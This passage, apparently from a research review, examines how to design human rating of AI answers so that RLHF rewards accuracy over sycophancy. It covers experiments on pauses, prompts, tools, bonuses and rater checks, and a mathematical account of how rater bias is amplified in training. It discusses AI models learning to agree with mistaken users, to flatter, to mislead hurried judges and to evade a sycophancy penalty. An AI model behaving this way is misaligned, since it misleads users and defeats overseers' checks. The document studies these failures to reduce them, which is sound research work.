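TRR 318, a German research centre, reports a similar result from two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants classified images with advice from an AI, and the researchers lowered the quality of the advice as each experiment went on. Telling participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

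More teaching may help. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports a study of 116 middle-school students, some of whom attended a two-hour workshop. Those who attended were better at judging an AI's answers in a science task and asked it more follow-up questions. The study measured only short-term effects. Its students were also younger than Puppart and Aru's and did a different task, so the length of the lesson may not explain why the results differed.

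### Helpful advice and likeable advice

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight styles of advice on how much they helped and how much people liked them. In the experiment, 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true. They gave a first answer, then could ask for advice and revise their answer. The design therefore combined two kinds of forcing, answering first and asking for the advice. People asked for advice 77% of the time, and average accuracy rose from 56% to 72%.

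One style explained the evidence step by step. For the claim that the Great Wall of China is made of reinforced concrete, it explained that the wall was built to withstand swords and spears, so it did not need concrete's strength, and that builders of the time used stone or packed earth. Sabouri and colleagues report that this style improved accuracy the most, by 21.6 percentage points, but it ranked third in preference. (Elsewhere they credit the largest gain to a plain statement of the evidence, which also ranked in the middle.)

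People preferred a style that supplied relevant-sounding facts but shifted attention away from the crucial one, even though its gain of 10 points was not statistically significant. After every claim, participants learned whether they were right, so they had some evidence of how well each style worked. Raters of AI answers usually get no such feedback, which would make it even harder for them to learn which answers had helped.

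The ranking is less precise than it sounds, because the third-placed style was statistically indistinguishable from three others. Each style was also tested on a different set of five claims, so some styles may have had easier ones. Of the 40 claims, 26 were false, so a style could raise accuracy just by making people more inclined to answer "false". That may be why advice containing deliberate absurdities improved accuracy by almost 18 points.

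Participants disliked advice that ended in questions, but those questions were often unhelpful, so the results don't show that people dislike whatever makes them think well. When the claim was that Phil Knight created the company ASICS, one adviser gave only the question "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" People took 18 seconds longer per claim with this style of advice than with a plain statement of the evidence, and they were not detectably more accurate. The question doesn't help someone who doesn't know the connection, so a low rating for it would be fair.

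Ratings become misleading when the extra effort does improve people's decisions. Suppose one assistant answers the question about the sun with a short, confident claim, and another explains how the atmosphere scatters light. If raters find the explanation tiring and mark it down, the reward model will learn to score short, confident claims higher. Training could also discourage an assistant from asking users for their own view before giving its opinion, or from listing reasons to doubt its answers. This is a prediction, since none of these experiments trained a model on the ratings, but a developer using RLHF could not tell from the ratings that the lower-rated answer had led to better decisions.

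Annoyance with the rating screen is less of a problem. If a compulsory pause irritates a rater who is comparing two answers, it should lower their opinion of both and leave the comparison much the same. Annoyance is more likely to distort ratings of single answers. For example, if a pause appears only when an answer agrees with the user, the rater may mark the answer down because of the pause, even when the answer is right to agree.

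### Slow answers that seem thoughtful

A delay can also make people like an answer more. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chatbot that began each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants used it for three tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving an email to a friend, and then rated its answers on seven-point scales.

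| Delay before the answer | Thoughtfulness |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 |

All the answers came from GPT-4o, so the delay by itself made them seem more thoughtful. People rated answers about 0.3 standard deviations more thoughtful after 9 seconds than after 2, which is roughly how much higher people rated the quality of an approving chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live chat experiment. People also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, though not significantly more useful after 20. The delay had no significant effect on how clear or trustworthy they found the answers.

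People don't seem to have used the time to think. They sent about as many prompts and copied text about as often regardless of the delay. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay and described its effect, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five said they had used the time themselves, for instance to plan their next request or reread the instructions. The tasks contained no planted errors, so the experiment can't rule out that some people read the answers more critically. But the higher ratings alone would give a developer no reason to think people had been more careful.

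NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* warns that people who associate slowness with quality may trust slower systems too much. The delay did not raise trust in this experiment, but the higher thoughtfulness ratings could still affect preference data. Raters comparing two answers may prefer one because it took longer to appear, so developers should display both at the same time.

The 30-second wait in the meal experiment may have had a different effect because people had a photograph to study and a definite choice to make. A rating screen could copy this by showing both answers and making raters wait before choosing. Raters would then have something to read during the wait and no reason to think the AI was still processing.

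### From taking advice to comparing answers

A person using an AI adviser wants to make a good decision and can reject the advice, whereas a rater compares finished answers and usually has to choose one. The two answers may contradict each other, which could prompt some thought without any forcing. If the sun is yellow in one answer and white in the other, the rater already knows that at least one is wrong. Forcing might therefore add less to a comparison than it did to a single piece of advice.

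What does carry over is that a fluent explanation can lead people to an answer they would have rejected by themselves, as the wrong advice did in the meal experiment. A rater who could have answered the user's question unaided may likewise lose that advantage after reading a persuasive falsehood. The forcing designs would need some changes to prevent this:

| Design | Version for raters | Main risk |
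|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Answer the user's question before seeing the pair | Raters who are wrong may favour the answer that matches theirs |
| Wait | Read both answers before the choice buttons start to work | Raters may use the time for something else |
| Ask for advice | Click to see an AI's critique of the answers | Careless raters may never click, and others may defer to the critique |
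| Say why it might be wrong | Name the most doubtful claim in each answer | Raters may pick a true claim that sounds surprising |

Asking raters for their own answer first looks the most promising for factual questions, because it records what they believed before either AI answer could persuade them. It would also help a developer find out why raters made mistakes. For example, a rater who chooses the answer that calls the sun yellow probably didn't know that it is white if their own answer was also "yellow". If they had first said "white", they either changed their mind or preferred the chosen answer for another reason.

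Answering first would help ordinary users much less when they rate replies to their own messages. A user who tells an assistant that the sun is yellow has already given an answer. A sycophantic reply repeats that answer, so comparing the two would only make the reply look right.

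## Trials that change how raters are asked, trained, equipped or paid

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned raters of AI answers to see an accuracy prompt, pause, or write a reason, and then measured how often they chose the correct answer or rewarded undeserved agreement. The closest experiments changed other parts of the job, by rewording the question, teaching raters a rule, giving them search engines, making one response more work than the other, or offering bonuses. None measured sycophancy, and some didn't use AI answers, but they show which changes affect people's choices.

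### A driving game with two ways to judge

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether a developer can change how people choose without changing what they value. Participants compared short clips of a van crossing a grid of streets. The van usually lost a point per move, gained one for a coin, gained 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Because the researchers had first taught everyone the scoring, they could work out which clip should win under a given rule.

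Suppose two clips start in the same place and last three moves. In one, the van picks up a coin but ends seven moves from its destination. In the other, it drives straight towards the destination and ends three moves away. The first clip has the higher score so far (−2 against −3), but the second shows better decisions, because the van can still finish with 44 points instead of 41. An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to assume some rule for how they choose, such as comparing the scores so far or comparing the decisions. If it assumes the first rule when people are using the second, it will draw the wrong conclusions from their choices.

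The researchers tried three ways to get people to follow one rule or the other. They displayed the relevant numbers beside each clip, trained people to work out the numbers and choose by them, or changed only the question. In the question experiment, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows how many choices fitted each rule with and without each change.

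| Change | People per group | Choices that fitted "score so far" | Choices that fitted "better decisions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the numbers had a large effect on both rules, but a developer who already knew the true score would not need raters. The equivalent for AI answers would be a label marking the false answer.

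Training worked about as well while people stayed in the same game. The researchers then trained other people in the van game and had them judge clips of a spaceship game with different point values. People who had learned to judge by the score so far still did so, but training in the other, harder rule had no effect on choices in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since people trained in the harder rule reported more difficulty focusing (2.4 against 1.2 out of 7) and less confidence in their calculations. That group also had less room to improve, because nearly three-quarters of the control group's choices already fitted the rule. A developer who trains raters on one task, such as spotting false claims, should check whether the training also helps with others, such as judging personal advice.

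Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only for one of the two rules. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random exit, neither of two new questions significantly moved choices towards the rule it was meant to encourage. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved choices towards a different rule. New wording therefore needs testing even when its meaning seems obvious. It may also have little effect when people already judge by the rule it is meant to encourage.

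The evidence on training and wording is weak. The statistical tests treated each person's roughly 50 choices as independent, although one person's choices tend to resemble each other. The researchers also excluded many people for failing comprehension or attention checks, including 33 of 60 in the first wording experiment. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned to judge decisions, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

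People trained to judge by the score so far mostly did so, even though their average agreement with the rule was only 4.2 out of 7. Raters can evidently apply a standard they don't fully share, which is encouraging for a developer who wants them to mark down flattery they enjoy. But they can also learn a poor standard, and someone who judges by the score so far will reward the van for driving away from its destination to fetch a coin.

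### Guidance, search engines and AI tools

The closest comparison that used real AI answers comes from the developer Skywork AI. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same raters judge three sets of answer pairs, each in a different way. For the first set, raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also saw an AI model's notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, what a good answer needed, and how to choose between the two. For the third, they had the notes and followed a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine when a task needed fact-checking and to have an AI model run any code whose correctness was in question. They could consult other AI models but had to make the final decision themselves.

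The researchers used each set of ratings to improve the same starting reward model, then tested the results on a collection of benchmarks.

| What raters had | Average score of the reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new ratings | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Added notes and guidance | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Added protocol, search and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before this comparison, the researchers had trained a reward model on each of the three sets and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The gain from plain rating is smaller than that, and the further gain from guidance is only slightly larger, at 0.7 points, so the particular pairs in each set could account for much of both gains. They are less likely to explain the 2.1-point gain from guidance to the full protocol.

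This is mainly a test of access to information. A rater who does not know what colour the sun looks from space can search for the answer, but would still have to guess if only prompted to be accurate. Deliberation may also have contributed, because requiring raters to check facts draws attention to them, and looking things up takes time. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another group with the same guidance and time but no search engine or AI tools. If that group had done nearly as well, slower thinking would explain more of the improvement.

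The scores also measure the reward model rather than the raters, so they don't show how many more correct choices the raters made, or whether the raters became less willing to reward undeserved agreement. Some of the gain could have come from subjects such as computer code, where sycophancy may matter little.

A separate comparison makes it less likely that the gain from the full protocol came from raters copying their AI tools' opinions. Filtering the pairs with AI judges alone raised the score by only 0.1, which the researchers say may reflect the judges' limited ability. Raters who defer to an AI only on the hardest questions, where they most need help, could still pass on its mistakes.

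NVIDIA avoided this risk when it collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the company encouraged raters to search the internet but banned AI tools. It also recruited people with relevant degrees or work experience to judge science and programming answers. Nobody has compared NVIDIA's rules with Skywork's on the same pairs.

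### When one response takes more work

Extra steps can change people's choices without making them more careful. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure and the question "Is this correct?" Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. Accepting the AI's figure took no extra work in either group.

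People who had to supply the right figure marked fewer suggestions as incorrect. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer of its correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% in the other group. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

A simple calculation shows why extra work might have this effect. (It is an illustration, not the researchers' own model.) Let V be how much a participant values giving the right response, k the cost of the extra typing, and p the chance that the AI's figure is wrong. Rejecting the figure is worth pV − k, and accepting it is worth (1 − p)V. The participant therefore rejects it only if

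p > 1/2 + k/(2V)

With no extra typing, raters will reject the figure whenever they think it is more likely wrong than right. If the effort of typing cancels out a fifth of the value of a right response, they will reject it only when they are more than 60% sure it is wrong, so someone who is 55% sure will let it pass. In the terms used for news judgments, the typing changes raters' response bias (how confident they must be to reject the figure) but not their discrimination ability (how well they spot errors).

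The same thing could happen with AI answers. If users have to explain what went wrong after a thumbs-down, while a thumbs-up takes one tap, some dissatisfied users will give no rating or a favourable one. If raters have to cite evidence only when they choose the answer that contradicts the user, more of them will choose the one that agrees. Requiring evidence only for the answer that agrees would push raters away from it, whether or not the user is right.

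Requiring the same step after either choice is fairer, although the work may still be unequal. Raters can more easily write that an answer is friendly and thorough than explain how the atmosphere scatters light. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge whether each suggestion is correct and another group fix those marked wrong. The judges would then have no reason to avoid either response.

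The experiment also found that people with a more negative view of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall. But they rejected more correct figures too, and four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, so recruiting sceptics might not help with a more reliable AI.

### Reasons written after the choice

NVIDIA's raters had to justify every choice in 10 to 50 words. Because all of them had to do this, the dataset can't show whether the requirement changed any choices.

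*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment suggesting that a reason written after a choice is a poor check on that choice. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer under a heading saying that they had selected it. People failed to detect the switch in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

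In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Earlier experiments had found the same blindness when people explained their choice of jam or of a face, but here it appeared in a task very like a rater's. The reasons people gave for answers they had not chosen did not differ in length or timing from their other reasons, so a developer could not use either measure to tell real reasons from invented ones.

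People in the study wrote their reasons too late to affect their choices, so the study doesn't show that reasons are useless. The page also showed only one answer, and participants had little cause to suspect a trick. Many of the pairs may have been close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time. One of Wu's recommendations is that raters state their criteria before they choose. For example, a rater might write down what a good answer about the sun should explain before choosing one. This resembles the cognitive forcing designs that ask people to answer before they see an AI's advice.

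Testing whether giving reasons helps requires a comparison group that makes the same choices without giving them. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students decided whether to adopt eight AI writing suggestions. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to justify each decision briefly and another 65 only to accept or reject. The first group had to justify both acceptances and rejections, which avoids the one-sided burden in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could run the same trial with pairs of AI answers instead of writing suggestions and add a third group that writes its reasons before choosing.

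### Comparison tables

A developer could give raters a comparison instead of asking them to write one. In *Predicting Text Preference Via Structured Comparative Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a tool in which a language model picks several aspects of two texts and fills in a table of what is unique to each text and what they share. Such tables often contain contradictions, such as listing a feature as common to both texts and then crediting it to only one, so the tool generates eight versions and selects the most consistent.

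In a small study, raters judged 96 pairs of AI answers and 98 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with three raters for each pair. They made a choice, saw a table, and could then change their minds. After reading tables selected for consistency, raters tended to change wrong choices to right ones, but tables made without that selection could mislead them. Some raters said the tables helped them understand the two texts, while others complained of invented content, particularly in the tables made without the selection.

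No group took a second look without a table, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. An answer also counted as right only if it matched the label already in the dataset, so a rater who noticed an error the original rater had missed would have counted as wrong.

Consistency doesn't guarantee truth either. A table comparing the two answers about the sun could list "explains the effect of NASA's camera filters" as a strength of the false answer without contradicting itself. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can still show raters invented information. For factual questions, a safer table might list only the claims on which the answers disagree, instead of strengths and weaknesses, so that raters know what to look up.

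### Telling raters what their choices are for

Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool have studied how people behave when they know their choices will train an AI. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' summary of this work, people often adjust their choices, and sometimes override their own judgment to teach the AI the norms they want it to have.

A note saying "Your choice will teach the assistant how to answer other people" could help with raters who recognise a false answer but choose it because it is kinder, by prompting them to think about those other people. Someone who would enjoy hearing that they were right to cut off a sister may not want an AI to tell everyone the same thing.

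But the note would not necessarily make raters value accuracy, because some may want to teach an assistant to be supportive rather than honest. It would probably help ordinary users more than paid raters, who are more likely to know already what their work is for.

### Bonuses and the limits of effort

Paying for accuracy should help if raters are capable of better work and need a reason to do it. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 base pay, for being among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on either kind of mistake.

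The bonus was small, and most people may have thought they had no chance of winning it. But the types of error people caught suggest that lack of ability was also a problem. They corrected 82% of typos in figures, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for measuring emissions.

A bigger bonus might not have helped. In the Nairobi experiment by Enke and colleagues, offering people a month's salary made them deliberate more but did little to reduce their biases.

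Other research on paid online work is mixed. A review by Beck and colleagues cites one study in which paying for performance increased engagement and two that found no effect. Higher fixed pay has not consistently improved label quality. In Nichols's news experiments, though, payment did make people more discerning. A developer could test whether this holds for its own raters by offering some of them a generous bonus for a few hundred comparisons with known answers. If their accuracy barely changed, reminders to try harder probably wouldn't do much either.

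### Checking raters' work

A developer can pay for good ratings only if it can recognise them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model this problem mathematically. In their model, a rater treats some pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. If η is the share of pairs treated carefully and p is the chance that a careful rater would choose answer A, then

P(A chosen) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

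A fully careful rater (η = 1) chooses A with probability p, and a fully careless one (η = 0) with probability 1/2. The developer can't see η, so it has to estimate η by checking some ratings against an expert's or by asking the rater to judge some pairs again. The researchers favour repeat judgments in many cases, because a careful rater and an expert may prefer different answers.

They then compare two ways of paying. A threshold bonus pays a fixed sum to raters whose checked work is good enough, while proportional pay rises with measured quality. Both work less well than they would if the developer could observe quality perfectly, but the shortfall shrinks as the number of checked ratings, n, grows. It shrinks roughly as 1/n with proportional pay and as 1/√(n log n) with a threshold bonus. Raising the number of checks from 25 to 100 would cut the shortfall to about a quarter with proportional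 pay and about two-fifths with a threshold bonus. These rates are approximations for large n, not forecasts for a particular rating job.

In the model, careless raters choose at random, which leaves out sycophancy. A rater who always rewarded agreement with the user would earn full pay under a scheme that relied on repeats. To reward raters for not favoring responses that wrongly agree with the user, the developer would have to include some pairs for which it knows whether the user is right.

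Checking raters against each other has a similar weakness. NVIDIA collected three to five ratings for each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The remaining ratings agree very closely (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because NVIDIA had removed those that didn't. If four raters believe the story about NASA's camera filters and a fifth knows it is false, this procedure discards the only correct rating.

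Checks are harder still when the raters are ordinary users. ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers to their question and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that these users have no incentive to choose carefully, and that a developer can't add test questions or ask for the same judgment twice. They propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answers more often, while users who click at random will choose each model about half the time.

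Cai and Li use the same formula, with p as the stronger model's average chance of winning among careful judges. If that chance is 70% and a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, the user's η is 0.5. The developer would estimate η from many of the user's choices and train only on data from users who seem attentive. In their tests, Cai and Li found that this filter improved the trained models.

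However, the filter could either discard or keep choices that reward sycophancy, depending on which model flatters more. A user who keeps choosing the weaker model because it flatters them would look inattentive, and the developer would discard their choices. If the stronger model were the one that flattered, the same user would look attentive, and the developer would keep their choices.

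## How rater error reaches the trained model, and what slower rating costs

Training can turn small rater errors into large model errors, so the value of a reminder or a pause depends partly on how much training amplifies the errors that remain. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyzed this amplification mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and tested parts of their theory on public reward models.

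### From rater bias to a reward gap

When a user is wrong, an answer can either agree with them or correct them. The reward model can learn directly to score one kind above the other only from pairs that contain one of each.

For each mixed pair, let P be the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues convert P to log-odds and average the result over all mixed pairs, giving more weight to answers that the model often writes:

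B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley–Terry formula describes raters' choices exactly and the developer has unlimited data, B equals the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections. If the formula fits less well, a small positive B doesn't guarantee a positive gap.

Raters can prefer the agreeing answer in most mixed pairs even when the average reward is higher for corrections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of agreeing answers are subtle and beat corrections 65% of the time, while the other 20% are blatant flattery and win only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 52.4% of comparisons, but their average reward is 0.28 lower than that of corrections, because the formula assigns a very low reward to flattery, which almost always loses.

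### What training does with the gap

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving too far from the starting model. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A weaker penalty makes the multipliers more unequal.

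Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, exp(r/λ)) / Z

Z is the average multiplier, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore makes the model more sycophantic if and only if agreeing answers have a higher average multiplier than corrections.

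With a strong penalty, this condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards, and sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have the higher average. With a weak penalty, a few very high-scoring answers can matter more than the average. In the flattery example, if all corrections have the same reward, training makes agreement slightly rarer when λ is 10 but more common when λ is 1, because at 1 it drops the blatant flattery and increases the subtle agreement that raters liked.

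A simpler example shows what a modest improvement in raters could achieve. Suppose all agreeing answers get one reward and all corrections get another, λ is 0.1, and the model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time before training. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by exp(gap/λ), where the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. The numbers below are hypothetical.

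| Raters choose the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Share of agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 94% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 48% | −0.08 | 0.45 | 10% |

The 55% row is close to the result of the Chatbot Arena audit. When only one answer wrongly agreed with the user, voters chose that answer about 55% of the time. If a prompt lowered that figure to 52%, the trained model would agree with mistaken users much less often than it would without the prompt, but still more often than before training. Training reduces sycophancy in this example only if raters prefer the correction more than half the time.

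The sizes depend heavily on λ. With λ at 1, the 55% preference would raise the share of agreeing answers only from 20% to 23%. Real answers also differ in length, clarity and other qualities, and these differences can strengthen or outweigh the effect of agreement.

### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for reward gaps in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions where the user either added a hint, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or challenged the assistant's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, an AI model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate.

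Agreeing answers had a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest. Because corrections scored higher on most prompts, an average over all prompts could hide a large group on which training would increase sycophancy.

The instructions to support the user may have affected more than agreement. They could also have made answers more confident or encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some questions had no correct answer, such as one in which the user asked for the assistant's favourite colour and suggested blue.

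The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts how sycophantic answers become when a developer selects them by reward. They had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This is partly to be expected, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the answers, but it shows that the gap carried over to another model's answers.

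They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. They compared only one pair of models, and the comparison can't show how much of the change came from rater bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that bias may be stronger when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers, because people may favour answers that match their own beliefs. They did not test this. If they are right, having someone else rate the answers could reduce the bias without slowing down the rating.

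They also propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the 55% row of the table, subtracting 0.20 would cancel the gap and leave the model as sycophantic as it was before training. But the developer would need software that could detect both the user's mistake and the model's agreement with it, and the model might learn to produce answers that evade it.

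### Random errors and shared errors

Collecting more ratings averages out random errors but not a lean that raters share, and a majority vote can make it worse. If each of five independent raters has a 55% chance of choosing the agreeing answer, the majority will choose it 59% of the time. Training only on the majority's choice would raise the reward gap from 0.20 to 0.38 and, with λ at 0.1, multiply the odds of agreement by about 43 instead of 7.4. Even if each rater's chance of choosing the agreeing answer fell to 52%, a majority of five would still choose it 54% of the time, nearly as often as a single rater with a 55% chance. Keeping all five votes as separate records would avoid exaggerating the lean but wouldn't remove it.

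*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that collecting more judgments does not remove a bias that raters share because of their working conditions. If a fraction f of judgments come from raters whose preferences have shifted by δ, the overall preference shifts by fδ. For example, a shift of 15 percentage points in a fifth of judgments moves the overall preference by 3 points.

Similarity between raters also makes the total less precise. If raters work in groups of n and their judgments within a group have a correlation of ρ, dividing the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent raters. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among raters of AI answers.

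The distinction matters for accuracy prompts because making raters more attentive could strengthen a shared bias. Suppose half of all ratings are random clicks, and the other half choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time because the raters can't spot the error. Overall, 55% of ratings then favour the agreeing answer. If a reminder stopped the random clicking without helping anyone recognise errors, that share would rise to 60% and the trained model would become more sycophantic. Attention helps only if attentive raters choose the correction more than half the time.

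### When the judge can't see the evidence

An early experiment seemed to show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to exploit hurried judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training made answers more convincing to people with three to ten minutes to check them, but barely more correct.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that serious bugs could explain much of the result. In the reading task, the model had to answer questions about long stories, but the software cut most of the stories so short that the remaining text did not contain the answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

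Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed most of the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, so they have not shown how convincing the corrected model's wrong answers would be.

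*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, was published with a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the story from one of the reward models because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. That reasonably describes some rating jobs. But the rerun suggests that a developer in this position should first give the judge the evidence, since a judge who hasn't read the story wouldn't find the answer by thinking longer.

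### What a slower rating costs

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually detailed timings. In the study, 32 professional annotators compared answers from HH-RLHF, then watched a replay of their work on each pair and explained their reasoning aloud.

| | Which answer is less harmful? | Which answer is more helpful? |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment (average) | 56 seconds | 57 seconds |
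| Judgment (median) | 48 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Judgment plus spoken reasoning (average) | 365 seconds | 333 seconds |

Adding the spoken reasoning took about six times as long as judging alone. The annotators explained their choices only after making them, so the study measures the time needed to collect reasons, not any gain in accuracy. A short written reason would probably take much less time than a replay and a spoken commentary.

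Suppose raters earn $15 an hour, a wage that *CrowdAgent* (2025) uses in one of its cost estimates. At the times above, an ordinary judgment of helpfulness costs about $0.24 and one with spoken reasoning about $1.39, before any fees or management costs.

Other measures take far less time. A ten-second reminder before every 25 comparisons would add less than 1% to the rating time. Disabling the choice buttons for the first 20 seconds would add almost no time with annotators like these, since most of them already took longer than that. It would slow down only the fastest ratings, which probably need it most. A 20-second pause after the rater has finished reading would add about a third to the time for every judgment.

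### Slower ratings, more ratings, experts or AI

A developer could pay for better feedback in several ways other than slowing raters down. The prices below come from different tasks and countries, so they are only a rough guide.

| Option | Approximate cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary judgment | $0.24 | Keeps random errors and any shared lean |
| Five ordinary judgments | $1.20 | Reduces random errors but not a shared lean |
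| One judgment with spoken reasoning | $1.39 | Unknown effect on accuracy |
| One judgment with search and AI tools | $0.10 to $0.70 | Raters may copy the AI's mistakes |
| One skilled reader's judgment | $1.50 to $3 | Few people are qualified |
| One AI judgment | From about $0.001 to $0.36 | May share the raters' lean |

Slowing every rating down would mean collecting fewer of them, but the loss may be acceptable for some purposes. A budget of $10,000 would buy about 41,800 ordinary judgments or 7,200 with spoken reasoning. For a developer measuring how often raters choose the agreeing answer, the smaller sample would raise the standard error from about 0.24 to 0.59 percentage points. A method that reduced raters' lean toward that answer by three percentage points would easily be worth that loss of precision. However, 7,200 judgments would cover fewer subjects, and a reward model needs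 examples from many subjects to score new answers well.

Collecting more data is a poor substitute for checking it. Liu and colleagues, whose raters used search engines and AI tools, report that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their training data brought almost no improvement. Raters spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each checked pair, which explains the wide price range in the table. In their earlier comparison, search and tools gave a larger gain than guidance alone, so extra time is probably better spent looking things up than reflecting.

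Cheap raters can also cost more than their advertised price. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of what "they" refers to in a sentence, discarded the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers, mainly for inattention, which raised the price of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 and were more accurate. If a reminder or a short delay kept more crowdworkers attentive, it could pay for itself by reducing discarded work, even if it didn't improve the work of those who were already careful.

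Experts are most useful when ordinary raters lack knowledge. Wen and colleagues paid skilled readers $1.50 for each judgment, or $3 if it was correct, and paid computer science and engineering students up to $9 for checking a program. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) says that labelling a large dataset from scratch with experts would be expensive and hard to organise because few are available.

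A developer doesn't have to choose experts for everything. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) describes how to divide a fixed budget between preferences, which cost 1 unit each, and preferences that come with the true answer, which cost ρ units:

ρ × (number with the true answer) + (number without) ≤ budget

Here ρ is a price, not the correlation used earlier. If a true answer made each judgment six times as expensive, a budget of 10,000 units could buy 1,000 judgments with true answers and 4,000 without. The judgments with true answers would show how far raters lean towards agreement, which no number of judgments without them could reveal.

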